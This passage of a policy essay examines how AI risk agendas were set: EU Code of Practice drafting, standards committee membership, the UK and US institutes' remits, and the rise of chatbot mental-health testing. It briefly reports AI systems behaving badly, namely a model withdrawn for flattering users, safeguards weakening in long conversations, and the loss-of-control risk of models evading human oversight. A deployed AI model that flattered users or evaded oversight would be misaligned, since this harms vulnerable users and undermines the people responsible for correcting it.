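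Something similar happened in the Senate. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned that some experts wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen". Two of those experts, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, testified that day but had no vote on a pause. Both had signed a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months.

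In 2026, slowing AI down was on the public agenda in bills, local ballot measures on data centres, and open letters, including one from AI company employees. This makes it hard to argue that industry had left people unable to imagine an alternative, a claim the 2023 letter had already cast doubt on. It doesn't contradict the finding about the state reports, most of which date from 2023 to 2025. People had formed the demand and written it down, but they mostly lacked a body that had to decide on it, since a bill can wait in committee without a vote and nobody has to answer an open letter.

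A ballot measure on a data centre does force a decision, but how fast AI should develop is a separate question. Someone may vote against the data centre because of its water use and have no opinion about the pace of AI. The state reports and the Senate hearing also addressed different questions. New Jersey was deciding how quickly its own offices should adopt AI, while Blumenthal was talking about whether companies should pause its development. A state could sensibly reject a delay in adoption and favour a pause in development.

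### What it would take to show capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. The hearings and committee reports show that companies had plenty of access and that officials often framed AI much as companies did. Neither fact establishes that policy went against the public interest or that industry influence caused it to.

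People disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and giving companies legal certainty. Someone who cares most about innovation could see a decision not to pause as a success, no matter who lobbied for it.

It is also hard to tell whether outside participants shaped a policy or were invited because of one already chosen. Of the 35 who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups, and the committee urged the state to adopt AI quickly. The companies may have persuaded the committee, but a state government that had already decided to adopt AI would also have invited companies, because it needed to know what they could sell it.

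Researchers could compare the 18 state committees to see whether those that heard from more companies paid less attention to risks. But they would need committees with similar instructions, and there are only 18 to choose from. Successive drafts of a single report might be more informative. If, for example, an early New Jersey draft had recommended waiting and that passage had disappeared after a meeting with companies, a researcher would know what someone had proposed, when it was dropped and whom to ask. The companies might have had a good argument, so the researcher would also need to find out what they said at the meeting.

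## How European AI standards were drafted

The European Union's Code of Practice describes how developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. Signing it is voluntary. The EU published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text in July 2025, so anyone can follow a single risk from draft to draft, as a researcher would want to do with New Jersey's report.

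Harmonised standards play a similar role for high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff. Systems that meet these standards are presumed to comply with EU law. The committee that writes the standards works mostly in private, so outsiders know its history largely from interviews, a campaign group's research and a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

### Who could change the Code

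The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules on general-purpose models, appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, the Commission received 430 submissions and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the process. Participants joined four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the risks of the most capable models.

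Any participant could ask the chairs to add, drop or reword an item, and could comment in writing on each draft. The chairs decided what to do with these requests, and participants didn't vote on the text. The chairs and vice-chairs also held separate workshops with model providers that other participants couldn't attend.

The chairs did the writing, so Corporate Europe Observatory's conclusion that providers would do most of the work seems too strong. But a company could use a workshop to explain why a duty was impractical, and nobody from a civil society group was there to disagree.

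The Commission then had to judge whether the finished Code was adequate. If it wasn't, or if the chairs missed the August 2025 deadline, the Commission could write common rules itself. Companies could also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that they complied with the Act. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets, these alternatives affected what the chairs could usefully propose. If the chairs expected a long list of compulsory risks to deter companies from signing, they had a reason to shorten it before any company complained.

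### From six risks to four

The Code's first draft listed six types of systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Four of them became the "specified systemic risks" that every signatory of the safety chapter must assess.

| Risk in the first draft | Place in the final text |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Specified systemic risk |
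| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk |
| Cyber offence | Specified systemic risk |
| Persuasion and manipulation, including large-scale disinformation | Specified systemic risk, under the name "harmful manipulation"; false content appears separately among the risks to consider |
| Automated use of models for AI research and development | No entry of its own; partly covered by the definition of loss of control |
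| Large-scale discrimination | Risk to consider |

The compulsory list had shrunk to these four by the third draft, in March 2025. The final text also says companies should consider other risks, such as major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, and harm to public mental health, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. Most of these never had their own entry among the six, so discrimination is the clearest case of a risk that was removed from the main list.

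Automated AI research lost its own entry, but the chairs covered part of it by defining loss of control to include risks from models that create or improve AI systems autonomously. A model that greatly speeds up research while people remain in charge fits less easily under that definition, although it could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Automated research and loss of control overlap enough that a careful drafter could merge them, so the chairs seem to have excluded only part of the risk, and to have done so as a matter of judgement.

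### What a company may now leave out

A signatory must treat the four specified risks as systemic for every model the safety chapter covers. For each risk, it must evaluate the model, estimate how serious the risk is, and define capability levels in advance, including at least one the model hasn't reached. For other risks, the signatory lists candidates, decides for itself which are systemic, and fully assesses only those.

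Suppose a new model can help attackers break into a power station, and also tends to rank job applicants with foreign names lower. The company can't decide that the first problem is outside the Code, but it can decide that the second isn't a systemic risk, describe how it reached that conclusion in its report to the AI Office, and do no more about it under the safety chapter. Moving discrimination to the second list therefore let each company decide whether to address it under that chapter. The AI Office does get some account of how the company chose, whereas the hospital engineer got none from the company's support desk.

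On paper, the Code addresses the engineer's own concern better. Its definition of loss of control includes people losing the ability to reliably direct a model, which might well cover an agent that acts on permissions nobody gave it. The company has to assess loss of control, but the Code doesn't prescribe a test that runs for weeks, so the company can still choose evaluations that last an afternoon.

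### The argument over the short list

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to the Commission to object that the third draft of the Code made it voluntary for companies to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the drafting because it thought the Code neglected threats to reliable information.

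The best argument for the short list comes from the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Discrimination fits the first condition badly. A simple program for sorting CVs can discriminate, and a more capable model may do so less. Helping a novice make a biological weapon fits it much better, because a weak model can't do that.

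A short list also gives companies more time to evaluate each risk. If a company has 60 weeks of evaluators' time for a model, it can spend 15 weeks on each of four risks, but only 4 on each of fifteen. In 4 weeks, it might do little more than run an existing test and write up the score.

But the definition doesn't cleanly separate the two lists. It also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risks. Manipulation isn't unique to advanced AI either. The chairs could reasonably answer that a more capable model is better at manipulating people, while greater capability doesn't obviously make discrimination worse. A critic could reply that companies will trust a more capable model with more decisions about people.

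Google complained that developers were outnumbered in the drafting. They were, since the process had about 1,000 participants and few companies build such models. Twenty developers, for example, would have made up 2% of the total. But participants didn't vote, so being outnumbered mattered less than it would have in a voting committee. Developers also had information that the chairs needed, and they could refuse to sign. These facts also make the separate workshops easier to defend, because the chairs had to find out whether companies could carry out the duties.

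For discrimination, the published texts best support exclusion by judgement, because the chairs could point to a legal definition that gives a serious reason for the change. The texts don't rule out exclusion by interest, since companies gain from having fewer compulsory assessments and met the chairs without their critics present. Records of what companies said in the workshops before March 2025 would be more informative than comparing the drafts further. If they showed that a company had asked the chairs to remove discrimination from the compulsory assessments because of the cost, and that the legal argument had appeared only afterwards, the evidence for exclusion by interest would be much stronger.

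Another European body, the committee writing harmonised standards, does have a work item on managing bias in AI systems. This makes it easier to believe that the chairs thought discrimination belonged elsewhere, but it also means that how bias is handled depends heavily on who writes the standards.

### The committee that writes the standards

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, bring together Europe's national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, to write standards on AI. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Different people can change a standard's text at each stage of its development.

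| Stage | Who can add, drop or reword an item | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission chooses the subjects | Lobby the Commission, which directly consults four recognised organisations |
| Drafting | Experts in working groups, whose convenors judge when there is consensus | Join through a national body or a recognised organisation |
| Public enquiry | The committee, after comments from national bodies and the public | Send a comment |
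| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the text | Persuade a national body |
| Commission review | The Commission accepts or refuses the standard | Write to the Commission |
| After acceptance | The Commission can restrict or withdraw its acceptance if a member state or the European Parliament objects | Persuade one of them to object |

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It found 143 experts, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The companies included Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei, although more than half of the corporate representatives came from European firms.

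The Observatory acknowledges that its membership list is incomplete. It couldn't confirm every claim of membership, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, it missed 57, and industry's share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing experts worked for companies or consultancies, to 68%, if all of them did. The Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias in who mentions JTC 21 online. That seems optimistic, because someone who sells advice on AI standards has more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does.

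The Commission has described the balance between industry and other participants in two different ways. In written answers to the Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry still made up the majority, but named several civil society groups active in the work and said that far more such groups took part than in other product safety standards. In February 2026, the Commission cited a questionnaire launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

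Both counts could be right if the survey treated consultants as independent. In the Observatory's own figures, 62% of the experts didn't work directly for a corporation. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on who pays the consultants, and they don't have to disclose that publicly.

### Seats, votes and costs

EU law recognises four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation, and the EU helps to fund them. They can take part in JTC 21 but can't vote. National delegations vote, after each national body has agreed a position with its members.

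Industry has a majority in the national committees whose membership is public. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up 4% of the French committee and 2 of the 89 members of the British one. In the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has a branch, while a small German firm will normally join only the German one. One expert described people from seven countries who supported similar views and turned out to have the same line manager.

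A company can't just instruct a delegation, though, because the delegation's head has to present the position that the national body agreed. Organisations without votes also hold some useful posts. Of the four recognised organisations, Small Business Standards convenes the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. A convenor who decides when a working group has reached consensus may have more influence on a paragraph than a delegation that votes on the whole text a year later.

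The money and time required probably keep out more people than the voting rules do. Participants pay fees to their national body and usually cover their own travel. One person from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work there and at most five wrote the standards. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, not just AI.

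This is mainly exclusion by capacity. If a trade union can't afford to send someone to the meeting, its amendment can fail without anyone rejecting it. The large companies that can afford to attend would also benefit from weaker requirements, so their interests get a better hearing without anyone having to arrange it.

### The definition of risk

The first major dispute was over whether JTC 21 should reuse an existing international standard. American companies wanted it to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, for quality management. The person who had edited that standard worked for Microsoft and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management item.

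Some of the committee's experts objected that the international standard defined "risk" as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could weigh its expected profit against the danger of discriminating against applicants. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the definition at the international level until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

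The objection succeeded. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and change what didn't suit the Act, and the Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The losing proposal, which powerful companies had backed, was excluded by judgement. The experts who objected had an unusual advantage because they could measure the draft against the law, and the Commission could refuse a draft that failed. An objection to long-run testing would be harder to win this way, because the Act doesn't mention how long a test should last.

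The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay so that the work would stay with ISO and IEC. Deliberate delay would be hard to distinguish from an honest disagreement about a definition, which would also have taken time.

### Comments that wait for the next edition

By October 2025 the standards were badly late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still make final comments on the drafts before a public enquiry. But if the national bodies responded positively to the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

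If the hospital engineer had found a gap in one of these drafts and commented on it during the enquiry, the committee could have fully agreed with her and still published the first edition without her change, because it would have reviewed her comment too late to include it. Companies would meanwhile have built their procedures around that edition, making her change more expensive to adopt later.

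Lack of capacity explains this well. The Commission had wanted the standards finished in 2025 and was urging CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay. The rule also applied to all comments, including companies'. But choosing only experts who were already active favoured those who had been able to afford to take part.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its objections to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September (case 1974/2025/MIK). The Observatory argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests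 on the committee. The Commission already has similar rules for the expert groups that advise it on policy.

The European Commission answered that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules. Those rules keep working documents inside the organisations, and under a code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, but the committee's online platform shows them only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission has no official record of whom the experts work for.

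It also argued that a draft isn't part of EU law until the Commission accepts the finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Disclosing preparatory documents before then, it said, would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the standards. Here an institution openly gives a commercial interest as a reason for keeping information from outsiders, but the interest is in selling documents rather than in weak safety rules.

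The Commission's objection to expert-group rules is only partly convincing. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude people from companies that provide AI systems, and the committee needs their technical knowledge. But publishing a list of employers wouldn't exclude anybody. About publishing one, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

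In April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president that the reply had clarified how officials monitored the committee but had left important questions about transparency open. The letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, adds that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished standards. The court had not decided whether this interest extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

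Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She reasoned in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave the standards a meaningful review before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

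Parts of this decision favor each side, but it doesn't settle whether industry dominates JTC 21. The Ombudsman judged the Commission's conduct, and the Commission can supervise a committee properly even if the committee is unbalanced. Her suggestions aren't binding, and outsiders who want to know which company proposed a paragraph still depend on what CEN and CENELEC choose to reveal.

### Energy data and the standards so far

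The month before, Anjinho had closed another inquiry, into the energy consumption of general-purpose AI models. The European Ombudsman announced the result in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption.

The duty to document energy use is separate from the Code's list of systemic risks, where the environment is only a risk to consider. The chairs most likely put it there as a matter of judgement, since energy use is hard to call specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, although training the largest models takes a great deal of electricity. But because lawmakers wrote the documentation duty into the Act, the chairs couldn't remove energy data from the agenda by leaving the environment off the compulsory list. Anyone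 who thinks the Commission is neglecting the data can cite the Act.

JTC 21's first standard for the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management, the subject of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and described it as part of a broader suite still in development. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has reported that its experts contributed from the beginning. The standard gained its legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

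The Commission has also proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs this process (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). This gives outsiders a chance to ask that the law itself provide for votes or published affiliations, so that these wouldn't depend on the goodwill of CEN and CENELEC.

Lawmakers have meanwhile delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, including many used in hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. If the Code's chairs left discrimination out because they expected the high-risk rules to cover it, they were relying on rules that will not apply until more than two years after the Code was finished.

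## Which risks AI evaluations cover

The Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess four risks, but someone still has to turn each one into something a company can measure. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help a novice make a nerve agent. Whoever chooses the evaluations influences which risks a company considers when deciding whether to release a model.

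### How a test puts a risk on the agenda

Companies' frontier safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has promised to act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies. All the policies METR studied for the first edition, in 2024, used thresholds, for example for the ability to help people develop biological weapons. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that their developers' own policies then required stronger protections.

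Before an evaluation can cover a risk, somebody has to write the test and decide which score is alarming, and a team has to run it on each new model and report to the people who approve the release. After that, the risk comes up at every release without anyone having to raise it. The hospital engineer's problem has no test, so it comes up only if someone mentions it. The obvious reply is to ask how common it is, which nobody knows because it hasn't been tested.

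Government tests have a similar effect. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute's findings inform policy and help companies decide how to deploy their models. A minister can consult its findings on cyberattacks, but the institute has none on subjects it never tested.

A test can also lead people to treat a risk as settled too early. Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that use a model, so testing the model alone cannot establish it. The engineer's agents misread their own notes partly because of how the hospital stores them, so a company could test the model in its own offices, find nothing wrong, and record the risk as covered.

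### Counting what developers and researchers cover

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the documents that seven American and Chinese developers had published about 29 model versions between 2022 and 2025 for words such as "toxic", "cyber" and "addiction", then read each passage to check that the word had the relevant sense. A topic counted as covered if the company discussed it, tested for it or said it meant to reduce it. Discrimination and hate speech were covered from the start, and cyberattacks and weapons got more attention in the last two years. Threats to users' mental health and thinking skills got very little attention.

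They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the main AI conferences. In 2025 they found 10 papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000. A fairer comparison is with the 2,000 or so papers that concerned safety, of which the 10 made up about one in 200. They found no papers on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work, and only two on addiction, one of them from 2023.

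Keyword searches miss some relevant papers. The published word list for mental health includes "psychological" and "emotional" but not "suicide", "self-harm" or "loneliness". Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many conference papers to check by hand, so they searched them with narrower terms, which avoid false matches but miss more relevant papers. Even if they found only a tenth of the relevant papers, the true number would be about 100, still only 5% of the safety papers.

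The choice of conferences probably matters more. Much of the research that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite on dependence and deskilling appeared in medical and psychology journals or at a conference on human-computer interaction. Their count is good evidence that people who build AI models rarely publish on these harms, but it doesn't show that scientists in general ignore them or how many papers there should be.

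They suggest five reasons for the gap:

- Companies deal first with risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination.
- Customers want accurate and inoffensive answers, while a chatbot that tells people to log off loses business.
- A slur is visible in a single reply, but dependence develops over weeks.
- Researchers who need publications choose problems for which data and tests already exist.
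- Universities tend to follow the companies' lead, because the companies have the money, computers and staff.

Chalkidis and Søgaard say that this list rests heavily on their own perception, and they don't test it. The third and fourth reasons are close to exclusion by capacity, and the others mostly concern someone's interest. The list omits exclusion by judgement, which is a real possibility. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most studies of these harms are one-off self-report surveys, so it is hard to tell whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. A developer who had read those studies in 2024 might reasonably have put the subject aside until better ones appeared.

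For *Bench-2-CoP*, a 2025 paper, Matteo Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort almost 195,000 questions from widely used public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into the EU's categories of model capabilities and tendencies. More than half of the relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up. None were about models evading human oversight, replicating themselves or developing AI autonomously, the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

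*Brainrot* and *Bench-2-CoP* counted different things, so someone who read only the first might conclude that AI testing neglects everyday harms in favour of catastrophes, and someone who read only the second might conclude the reverse. Public benchmarks leave out much of the testing that companies and governments do for dangerous capabilities, and the British institute had published a set of self-replication tests a few months before *Bench-2-CoP* appeared. The number of questions is also a crude measure of effort, since one task in which a model tries to copy itself to another computer may take longer to build than a thousand multiple-choice questions.

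### How Britain's institute got its remit

The Star traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, how fast AI was advancing. The companies whose models the institute tests therefore helped persuade the government that it needed one. This is agenda-setting in the broad sense, but weak evidence of capture, because the companies were warning about their own products.

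The institute's original scope was wide. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), planned evaluations covering weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and societal impacts such as psychological effects and biased outputs. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A statement to the UK Parliament added that it would test open and closed models from any country.

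In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts, to support studying risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But the survey also covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, so it doesn't justify leaving bias out of the institute's work. Dobbe points out that the survey's writers didn't explain how they chose their list of risks. A minister set the institute's new scope by announcement, without a vote in Parliament.

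The AI Security Institute continued some work on everyday harms after its change of name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, included a survey in which about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support in the past year. But the new name gives a manager who wants to cut this work an easy argument for doing so.

The risks covered also depend on which models are tested. In its first year, the AI Security Institute focused on systems likely to match or beat the most capable ones available. This is sensible for finding new dangers, but it tends to miss companion apps, which may run on weaker models and still have millions of emotionally attached users.

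The institute also needs companies to give it those models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Three months later, Anthropic was withholding a model from it. An evaluator in this position might avoid tests that a company would dislike, much as people in Gary avoided the subject of smoke. There is no direct evidence that the institute does this, and its November letter to the Prime Minister is some evidence against it, because companies are unlikely to have welcomed its findings. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that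 they would work for more powerful systems.

Companies can also affect what outside evaluators publish. Byrne said in the Commons session he transcribed that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He didn't give Anthropic's reasons, and a redaction may protect a security measure as well as a reputation.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, set out the technical practices the institute considers most urgent. The institute argued that progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It was "not seeking to mandate requirements", but hoped that the resulting practices could later inform formal standards. If they do, companies may spend years measuring the risks the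 institute chose in 2026, and anyone raising a concern missing from the list would have to persuade a standards committee as well.

### The dispute over what British rules should address

British politicians disagree about which risks to regulate and how strictly. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms that have already happened, such as effects on mental health.

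People who worry most about catastrophe usually want rules for the models themselves. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants the government to keep Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In 2024 the case for such rules depended on abilities AI might one day have, but since then Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

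Ministers have preferred to regulate how people use AI. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister answered a question about existential risk by citing existing rules on AI at the point of use and new powers over chatbots. In September, Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train such a model there. That would leave Parliament nothing to decide, but a lawyer quoted by Breese thought the claim overstated, since a developer who copies protected work risks a lawsuit, which is different from a ban on training.

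Advocates of human rights have had trouble getting an answer from the government. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI that stressed equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. The government's reply was due on 14 November, but it had not published one by 17 November. At the end of November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that humans must always keep control of AI. None of the Prime Minister's four principles mentioned discrimination. The omission could be exclusion by judgement, since AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen sharply that month and the institute had just written to him about control, or it could reflect which letter reached him.

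### The American centre

The US centre went through a similar change. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", on the day that technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

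The centre's latest name is a poor guide to what it tests. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. The June 2025 instruction, which uses the word "demonstrable", is more informative. Researchers can demonstrate that a model finds security flaws by having it find some, but demonstrating that people will lose control of a future model is much harder. If the centre took "demonstrable" literally, it would wait longer than the British institute before studying loss of control.

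Both governments have moved away from bias and towards security. But the British institute has published its priorities, so outsiders can read and dispute them. The American centre no longer publishes its research, which makes it harder to tell whether a concern is among its priorities.

### Should a government evaluator's remit be narrow?

One argument for a narrow remit is the severity of extinction. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years above 10%, as reported in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Even if the chance of extinction in that time were only 0.1%, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive would be 8 million, slightly more than the number of people who die by suicide worldwide in a decade.

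Governments also have information that other evaluators don't. The AI Security Institute notes that state-backed evaluators can use national security information in their tests. A university that can survey chatbot users about loneliness can't easily find out what a particular terrorist group has tried and failed to make. Staff with this expertise are scarce, and even Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want the British institute to take on new work, warn against overstretching these staff.

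The severity argument is weaker than it looks because it compares risks by total harm, when the better comparison is how much harm one more evaluator would prevent. A hundredth specialist in biological weapons might add little, while the first person to test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager over several weeks might quickly find a problem the company can fix. Nobody has good figures for how much harm either would prevent.

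A narrow remit also relies on other organisations to cover the remaining risks. In Britain, regulators can act on chatbots once people are using them, but few organisations besides the institute see a model before its release. Its choices also affect other countries, because several other national institutes use its testing software. If it doesn't build a test for emotional dependence, those institutes have to build one from scratch.

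A reasonable compromise would keep the institute's scarce weapons and cyber specialists on their own subjects and let outside psychologists test a model during the institute's early access to it. Those tests would take up some of the limited time before release, and companies would have to agree to them.

### How chatbot mental-health harms entered testing

Emotional reliance on chatbots is one concern that did become part of AI evaluations. In about three years, it went from an item in academic lists of risks to a routine test at OpenAI.

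| Date | What happened | State of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A widely cited list of language-model risks includes harms from how people interact with chatbots | A named risk without a routine test |
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot for weeks | No visible change |
| August 2024 | OpenAI describes signs of attachment among early testers of its GPT-4o model | A subject for further study |
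| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | No standard test of reliance |
| March 2025 | Researchers from MIT and OpenAI report on nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks | Evidence that heavier users are lonelier and more dependent |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 and says that it is working on ways to measure emotional dependence | Tests in development |
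| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI | Public pressure for tests |
| September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots | Regulators ask for evidence |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests | A routine test before release |
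| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits follow, and OpenAI publishes results for GPT-5.1 on the new tests | Published scores |

The order of events only partly supports the idea that the lawsuits forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI was already working on the measurements 19 days before the Raines sued, and had helped with the MIT study months before that. In April 2025 it had also withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. But all of this except the 2024 description of attachment came after Garcia had sued a competitor, so OpenAI knew that such cases could reach a court. The Raines' lawsuit probably made the work more urgent. OpenAI's internal plans from summer 2025 would be better evidence, particularly if they gave a date for introducing the tests.

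The lawsuits also made the harm easier to see than the surveys had. Chalkidis and Søgaard think that companies neglect mental health partly because the harm is hard to see in any one reply. The Raines had months of their son's conversations and quoted them in their complaint, so readers no longer had to infer the harm from a correlation between loneliness and hours of use. In Kingdon's terms, the deaths opened a policy window, and people who had been working on measurements had something ready to propose.

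OpenAI had long tested how its models respond to messages about suicide and self-harm, so anyone counting topics would have marked suicide as covered. According to the Raines' complaint, the company's own systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. In the suicide and self-harm test results that Anthropic published that December, its models also did worse in longer conversations than on single messages. The hospital engineer had asked for longer tests for much the same reason.

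Measuring suicide risk among ChatGPT users changed how large the problem looked. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A manager could accurately have called the problem rare, based on the percentage, or enormous, based on the number of people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of these people worse, since many people at risk of suicide would talk to a chatbot even if it had no effect on them.

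The public record doesn't show which of the three causes explains the earlier delay. OpenAI had called these harms hard to measure, which suggests exclusion by capacity, and had said they seemed uncommon, which suggests exclusion by judgement. It also earned money from people who kept talking to ChatGPT, which could have been a reason to delay.

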